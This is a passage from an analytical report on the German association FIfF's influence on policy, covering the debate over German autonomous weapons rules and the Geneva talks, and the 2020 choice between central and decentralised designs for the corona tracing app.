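The best case for FIfF's influence is that it may have worked through its alliances, which no single document would reveal. Peace groups can say that killing by machine is wrong, but ministries can dismiss them on technical questions. Computer scientists can explain why a remotely piloted drone is a step towards an autonomous one, and FIfF has put this argument into joint campaigns for years. Its partners then spread it. *Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis*, a November 2024 paper by Çetin and Jennifer Menninger, makes detailed demands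 to the government on autonomous weapons. Menninger also spoke at FIfF's 2026 conference.

This account is plausible for the drone decision of December 2020, when the argument was public, the alliance was active and the SPD was undecided. It is much weaker for the wording on autonomous weapons, because that wording came before most of the documented activity and became narrower while the activity continued. At best, the alliances helped keep the subject on the agenda.

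### The new rules for the armed forces

The armed forces' current rules are in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (concept K-9000/102), which the defence ministry (BMVg) put into force on 9 April 2026. The ministry kept it classified for four months and released a public version in August. Fersen's *Deutschland lässt sich die Tür bei letalen autonomen Waffensystemen offen* (2026) is a detailed critical account of the concept, written for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a peace policy circle close to the SPD.

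Its central statement is that human control "is not to be equated with human interaction". Not every use of a weapon requires a person to intervene, and the degree of involvement depends on the situation. It can be lower in air combat or at sea than in a city. Germany and France consider control sufficient if people understand how the system works, approve its rules of use, carry out the legal review that international law requires for new weapons, and precisely define the mission's goal, types of target, duration and area.

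The ministry's first reason is speed. Eckert (2026) obtained two examples from the ministry for *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv. In one, a crew member releases a ship's defence system, which then fights off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. In the other, a system lays down suppressive fire on enemy positions to rescue soldiers who have been cut off. The ministry also argues in the concept that people sometimes make more mistakes than AI systems and react more slowly. The government told the Bundestag that AI-supported loitering munitions (single-use drones that circle over an area until they attack) are necessary for credible deterrence.

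The first example is easy to defend because incoming missiles leave no time for a person to confirm each shot, and navies have used automatic defences for decades. The rescue is harder to defend because enemy positions contain people, some of whom may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also resembles a case Kreowski had raised in his 2020 letter, where he asked what a promise never to use autonomous weapons would be worth once somebody said that soldiers needed them for protection.

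The ministry maintains that the decision to use military force stays with people, and the Bundeswehr (2026) uses similar words on its website. In 2020 the government had told the Left's parliamentary group that a person must decide on, control and be responsible for the use of a weapon. The two positions are compatible if "the decision" means the order that starts the mission. Fersen objects that whoever sets a frame decides about categories, not about the individual whom the system then finds and attacks. When Eckert asked which steps of an attack a person must decide, the ministry's spokeswoman did not specify.

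In a footnote, the ministry defines the lethal autonomous weapon systems Germany wants to prohibit. Such a system must be primarily intended to use lethal force against persons alone. It must also perceive its surroundings, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. Because a weapon must meet every condition, the definition excludes one that does not learn or one built to destroy vehicles as well as people. Fersen asks which existing or planned device would qualify. A researcher had already told a Bundestag committee in 2020 that the ministry's definition was too narrow.

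Specialists disagree about the concept. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, a member of the scholars' network against robot weapons since 2010, had criticised Germany for lacking an up-to-date official position, which in his view also made it harder to talk to worried civil society groups. In July 2026 he and his colleague Vanessa Vohs welcomed the new rules. Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, FIfF's partner in the 2024 call against targeted killing, replied that the document contains no guard rails or clear restrictions.

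Sauer and Vohs make a reasonable criticism of the old "human in the loop" formula, which the technology assessment office had also considered far too crude in 2020. A person who presses a button without understanding the situation controls very little. The stricter idea of "meaningful human control", which many campaign groups prefer, requires people to have adequate information about an attack, start it by their own action and be accountable for it. A mission frame can meet the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on how much can change between launch and attack, and the concept sets no general limit on the time or area involved.

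### Germany in the Geneva talks

The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2020 Germany wanted non-binding rules, while the Greens and the Left called for a binding ban, if necessary without the major military powers. By 2024, with a Green foreign minister, the government supported a legally binding protocol and a two-tier approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. Germany had moved closer to FIfF's position on the legal form, and the Greens' entry into government is the obvious explanation. But the group of weapons it proposed to ban stayed small.

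Even then, Çetin and Menninger thought Germany was too timid. They criticised it for insisting on the Geneva forum, where a single state can block a result, and for not endorsing the closing statement of a Vienna conference on the subject. They also demanded a national guideline for autonomous weapons. The ministry's concept now provides one, though not the kind they had hoped for.

Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by parliament's research service, describes the version of the two tiers that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch support. States would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. They would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. These limits overlap with the German mission frame. Germany and the Red Cross disagree mainly over weapons that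 target people, which the Red Cross would ban altogether and Germany would ban only if nobody has any control over them.

In the early hours of 5 September 2026, government experts agreed on a non-binding text, and Germany joined the consensus. According to Fersen, the United States and Russia had pressed for softer wording until the last night, and the director of the Stop Killer Robots campaign said that three years of work had been considerably diluted in the final hours. Eckert reports that Germany, too, had sought more room for autonomous weapons during the talks and argued that permanent direct human control was unnecessary.

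On 17 November the legal scholar Christian Marxsen (2026) wrote in *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg* that states had failed to ban fully autonomous weapons or agree on a convention, and he urged Germany to work hard for international rules. The September text was to serve as the basis for negotiations at the treaty's review conference that month. On 6 November the Deutscher Bundestag's research service had considered a binding protocol possible but rather unlikely, because the United States and Russia reject one.

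The debate has reached the governing parties. In December 2026 the SPD member of parliament Ralf Stegner called for clearer rules on the armed forces' use of autonomous weapons, with regard to the defence ministry's AI concept (*Stegner fordert klarere Regeln für KI-Waffen*, 2026). His party had signed the pledges of 2013, 2018 and 2021. It is now part of the governing coalition, and the defence ministry wrote the concept under an SPD minister.

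## Public debate, the corona tracing app and the limits of a volunteer association

FIfF's best-documented part in a national debate concerned the corona tracing app. In April 2020, six of its members analysed the risks of such an app before Germany had built one. By the end of the month, the federal government had dropped the design that FIfF considered more dangerous. Apple, Google and several hundred researchers had also wanted this.

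### Two designs for one app

The app was meant to warn people who had been close to someone infected with the coronavirus. In both designs, phones near each other exchange short identifiers by Bluetooth. The identifiers change regularly and contain no location. The designs differ in where they match the identifiers.

*Mit Kontaktdaten gegen die Pandemie* (van Basshuysen and White 2021) describes a central system in which the server gives every user a permanent pseudonym and generates their changing identifiers. Suppose Anna and Ben sit next to each other on a train for an hour, and Anna tests positive two days later. Her phone uploads the identifiers it has received, including Ben's. The server then calculates the risk of the encounter, looks up Ben's pseudonym and notifies him.

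In a decentralised system, the phones generate the identifiers themselves. Anna's phone uploads only the daily keys from which other phones can derive the identifiers it has sent out. Ben's phone regularly downloads the keys of all infected users, finds a match and calculates the risk itself, so the server holds no record that Anna met Ben.

Central matching lets public health officials see how many people the app warns and how many of them later test positive. Van Basshuysen and White add that it would let users report an infection at the first symptoms, without waiting for a laboratory result. If few of a person's contacts then fell ill, the server could release them from quarantine. The disadvantage is a central record of contacts, which a government or a hacker could use to work out who meets whom.

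### From 14 to 26 April 2020

At the start of April, the German government was backing PEPP-PT, a European consortium that came to favour central matching. A rival group led from Switzerland was developing a decentralised protocol called DP-3T. The FIfF members who met then were sceptical of any tracing app. FIfF (2020) describes their work as damage limitation, in that they wanted to strengthen the least intrusive type of app if nobody could stop such apps. They therefore chose from the outset to analyse a decentralised app.

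On 10 April, Apple and Google announced a joint Bluetooth interface that they would open only to decentralised tracing apps. Four days later, FIfF published the first version of its analysis, *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung für die Corona-App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020). At about the same time, the German government announced that it would build its app on PEPP-PT.

On Monday 20 April, more than 300 researchers in IT security and privacy published an open letter warning against apps that could collect data about the population on a large scale. Not all of them objected to the German plan. In *Offener Brief zu Kontaktverfolgungs-Apps beim Coronavirus* (2020), the Science Media Center's collection of expert statements for journalists, a professor of software engineering in Paderborn said he had signed mainly because the letter called for openness. He considered a central app quite feasible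 in Germany.

The health ministry nevertheless published plans for central matching that Wednesday. On Friday 24 April, FIfF and five other German organisations wrote to the health minister, Jens Spahn. The other signatories of Chaos Computer Club's *Offener Brief* (2020) were the digital policy associations D64 and LOAD, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, the Chaos Computer Club and the foundation Stiftung Datenschutz. The six organisations called the plan the most problematic of the available designs and wanted an app, "if at all", only on a decentralised basis. They also rejected any obligation to use it, including indirect pressure such as shops admitting only people with the app.

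On Sunday 26 April, Spahn and the head of the chancellery, Helge Braun, told a newspaper that the government now favoured a decentralised design. DW's *Germany U-turns on coronavirus app* (2020) reports that the Fraunhofer institute working on PEPP-PT had learned the day before that it was off the project. The institute learned this one day after the six organisations wrote their letter. The letter may have added last-minute pressure, but the government was probably already reconsidering its plan.

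### What the assessment added

Before high-risk data processing begins, EU law requires whoever runs the system to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks to people's rights. None of the bodies planning the corona tracing app had published such an assessment, so FIfF wrote a model one on its own initiative.

Its six authors examined the whole process, including servers, laboratories, health offices and operating systems, while most of the public discussion considered only the app. They also treated the operator as the main threat, because the operator has the most power over the data and may later want to use it for something else. Most debate about security concerns hackers or curious neighbours.

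Using this approach, they found a weakness in the decentralised design itself. When Anna's phone uploads her keys, it reveals its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to the server. Only infected people upload keys, so an operator who stores the address with the keys has health data about an identifiable person, however random the keys look. The six wanted legal, organisational and technical barriers to prevent this. Two of them, Rehak and Kühne, later gave an example in *The processing goes far beyond "the app"* (2022), in which one body could receive the uploads and remove the addresses, and another could run the server that distributes the keys.

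The authors found other risks that decentralisation does not remove. Bluetooth passes through walls, so the app might warn someone about an infected neighbour in the next flat, and no proposed system had a way to withdraw a false alarm. Employers or event organisers might require the app for entry, so using it would not really be voluntary. Apple and Google could gain access to contact data through their operating systems. FIfF's press release *Data Protection Risks of a Corona App* (2020), published on 29 April, three days after the government's reversal, called the decentralised model "clearly preferable" but not free of serious risks.

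The assessment was mainly a list of conditions for a decentralised app, and secondarily an argument for choosing one. This matters for judging FIfF's influence because ministers could adopt the decentralised design without accepting any of the conditions, and to a large extent they did.

### Why the government changed course

Apple and Google had the most direct means of pressure. iPhones did not let ordinary apps send regular Bluetooth signals in the background, so Singapore's centralised app worked on them only while it was open and the phone was unlocked, which drained the battery. Their new interface removed this obstacle, but governments with centralised apps could not use it.

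For *Governing digital crisis responses* (2022), Buesching, Steininger and Veit interviewed two senior people from German politics, one with inside knowledge of the health ministry and one from parliament. The first said that without Apple and Google's interface Germany would have faced technical problems it could not easily solve, and that putting pressure on Apple did not look promising. The second had never really understood why the change came so abruptly, but was certain that the two companies had influenced it.

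The ministry insider gave another reason, unrelated to protest. Officials had at first preferred central storage because they saw no other way to find out whether the app worked. They later realised that user surveys and voluntary data donations could provide much of that information, so they could evaluate a decentralised app too.

Other governments' choices help to separate the causes. Switzerland and Austria had already opted for decentralised designs, which the six organisations cited to Spahn as proof that an alternative existed. The European Parliament also supported decentralisation, as Schwartz (2020) reported for the American broadcaster NPR. England began with a central app, could not get it to work properly on iPhones and then adopted the companies' interface. It ended up with the same design as Germany, so a government could adopt that design for technical reasons alone.

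France faced the same restrictions, asked Apple in vain to lift them, and launched a central app anyway. About 1.9 million people downloaded it in the first three weeks, but it sent only 13 warnings. A central app was therefore difficult but still possible under the companies' terms, and the German government still had a political choice. Spahn and Braun said they wanted an app with strong acceptance from the public and civil society. A central app was unlikely to achieve that because 300 researchers and six well-known organisations opposed it.

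*Germany's epic corona-tracing debate*, an analysis by the Greens-affiliated Heinrich Böll Foundation, reports that the federal IT security office had also found 49 errors in PEPP-PT's Android app. It adds that critics saw the reversal as a victory for big technology companies more than for civil society. Van Basshuysen and White mention both the six organisations' open letter and the insistence of Apple and Google. FIfF members Rehak and Kühne are closer to the critics. They write that the companies used their power to "enforce" a decentralised design against the intentions of many governments. They welcome the result but call the way it came about highly problematic. Campaigners have little reason to credit others, so their account is fairly strong evidence against a large role for FIfF.

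The preference attainment formula gives a positive score of 1 here. On a scale where 0 means no app, 1 a decentralised app and 2 a central one, policy moved from 2 to 1. FIfF's members would have preferred 0, while the letter accepted 1, but both positions give the same score: |0 − 2| − |0 − 1| = 1 and |1 − 2| − |1 − 1| = 1. However, if FIfF had not signed, the letter would still have had five signatories and Apple's terms would have been the same, so the government would very probably have made the same decision.

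### Demands met and unmet

FIfF's influence is clearer in the official impact assessment, which appeared on 15 June 2020, one day before the Corona-Warn-App itself. It runs to more than a hundred pages and lists FIfF's model as one of its bases, alongside guidelines from the European data protection authorities and texts by the Chaos Computer Club and the association Digitalcourage. The law does not require operators to publish such an assessment, but FIfF and other civil society groups had demanded publication, and the operators complied.

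Two weeks later FIfF replied with a detailed critique, *Analyse und konstruktive Kritik der offiziellen Datenschutzfolgenabschätzung der Corona-Warn-App* (Bock, Kühne and colleagues, 2020). It praised the app as technically outstanding and said that on some points the official team had gone further than FIfF had in April. But it criticised the team for concentrating on the app, which FIfF had warned against, and for leaving out the operator as a possible attacker. The team had named FIfF's model as a basis but had not adopted its method.

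| FIfF's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Matching on the phones | Government decision of 26 April 2020 |
| Publication of the official assessment | Published on 15 June 2020 |
| Open source code for all components | Met for the app and its servers; Apple's and Google's code still secret in 2022 |
| Secure separation of uploaded keys from IP addresses | A plan by the operator to delete the addresses immediately, which FIfF considered inadequate |
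| A law fixing the app's purpose and forbidding its misuse | Not met; the app relied on users' consent |
| A way to withdraw false alarms | Still missing in 2022 |
| No purpose beyond warning contacts | Later additions included venue check-ins and vaccination certificates |

A law governing the app was the most important of FIfF's unmet demands. If an app relies on consent, its operator decides what users agree to, and they can only accept or refuse. FIfF wanted parliament to set the app's purpose and limits instead. In an interview with netzpolitik.org, which FIfF (2020) reprinted, Kirsten Bock pointed out that the app had spread widely and that its operator could easily change its functions. She conceded that a law could make matters worse, for example if parliament obliged hospital staff to install the app. The official team saw no need for a special law.

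Assessments differ on whether FIfF's side was right about the design. Van Basshuysen and White argue that the German debate gave privacy too much weight. Between September 2020 and mid-February 2021, app users shared about 246,000 positive results, while almost ten times as many people in Germany tested positive. They think a central app could have warned contacts sooner, with privacy risks not much greater than those of the decentralised one. But low use would have weakened a central app too, and distrust might have reduced use further. The civil liberties organisation Liberties concluded from the same app that data protection does not hinder innovation or public safety.

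### Who noticed FIfF

FIfF's work on the app reached people outside its own circle. Within about a week of publication, security researchers at Ruhr University Bochum recommended it to journalists through the Science Media Center as a detailed analysis of the legal and organisational questions. Netzpolitik.org published a long interview with Bock, although the site is not a neutral judge of FIfF's importance. The official assessment is the best evidence that the work was noticed, because the people who wrote it had no reason to promote the association.

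Accounts of the decision usually credit others. DW's report on the reversal mentions the hundreds of scientists, but neither FIfF nor the letter of the six organisations. Buesching and colleagues describe the letter as coming from several renowned digital associations, "including the Chaos Computer Club". Their interviewees also mention the club, which took part in an expert discussion on data security. The ministry insider considered the club's trust essential to the app's success. FIfF had written the longer analysis, but the officials wanted the approval of an organisation the public already knew.

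There is less evidence of outside attention to FIfF's work on military AI. Most of its documented statements on the subject appeared in its own magazine, at its own conference or through allied groups. These channels show what FIfF thinks and help its allies share arguments, but they give little indication of how many other people it reaches.

In 2024, for example, FIfF and two partners called for outlawing targeted killing with support systems such as Lavender. Because soldiers still carry out the attacks, Lavender is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, and a ban limited to weapons beyond human control would not cover it. FIfF and its partners therefore focused on the practice of killing selected people with the help of such software, whoever gives the final order.

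This idea is harder to turn into law than a ban on a type of weapon. Armed forces use software for many kinds of target selection, and a court would have to decide when its use makes an attack criminal. The call is evidence of FIfF's position and alliances, but evidence of its effect would have to come from independent reporting or from politicians who took up the demand.

The 2026 dispute over the armed forces' AI rules followed a similar pattern. Christoph Marischka's public criticism came from an allied group, so it may have helped FIfF's cause but does not count as media coverage of FIfF.

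### What a small association can and cannot do

FIfF's experts usually earn their living elsewhere. Bock, for instance, worked full-time in data protection when she helped write the model assessment. The six authors wrote the first version in fourteen days, and the English edition of the second is 97 pages long. A ministry or company would have had to pay specialists for such work, and FIfF could publish it for anyone to use.

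FIfF's independence also made its analysis sharper. It could describe the app's future operator as the main attacker because it did not depend on that operator for a contract. In June it suggested that the state might have to do without Apple's and Google's interface if nobody could inspect it, which SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the companies that built the app, could hardly have recommended.

This kind of work suits an association whose members give their time in bursts. The assessment had a clear subject that several members knew from their jobs, and the public was already interested. FIfF could also work quickly, as it did when it issued a press release the day after the Bundestag's trojan vote in 2017. It is harder for people with other jobs to keep up regular contact with a ministry, attend weekday meetings at short notice, and follow a project through each new version. The app's later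 functions were added one at a time, so following them required this sustained attention.

Better-funded groups can pay people to do this work. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation founded in the United States that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has professional policy staff. A fair comparison would use both groups' spending and paid hours in Germany for the same year, because a worldwide budget is a poor guide to work in Berlin, as is FIfF's membership to the time its volunteers give. Money is only part of the explanation, since the Chaos Computer Club also relies largely on volunteers, yet it was the group whose approval the ministry wanted.

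Alliances partly make up for FIfF's small size. FIfF signed the letter to Spahn with a professional society, a hackers' club and associations from different political camps, which made it hard to dismiss the criticism as the view of one small group.
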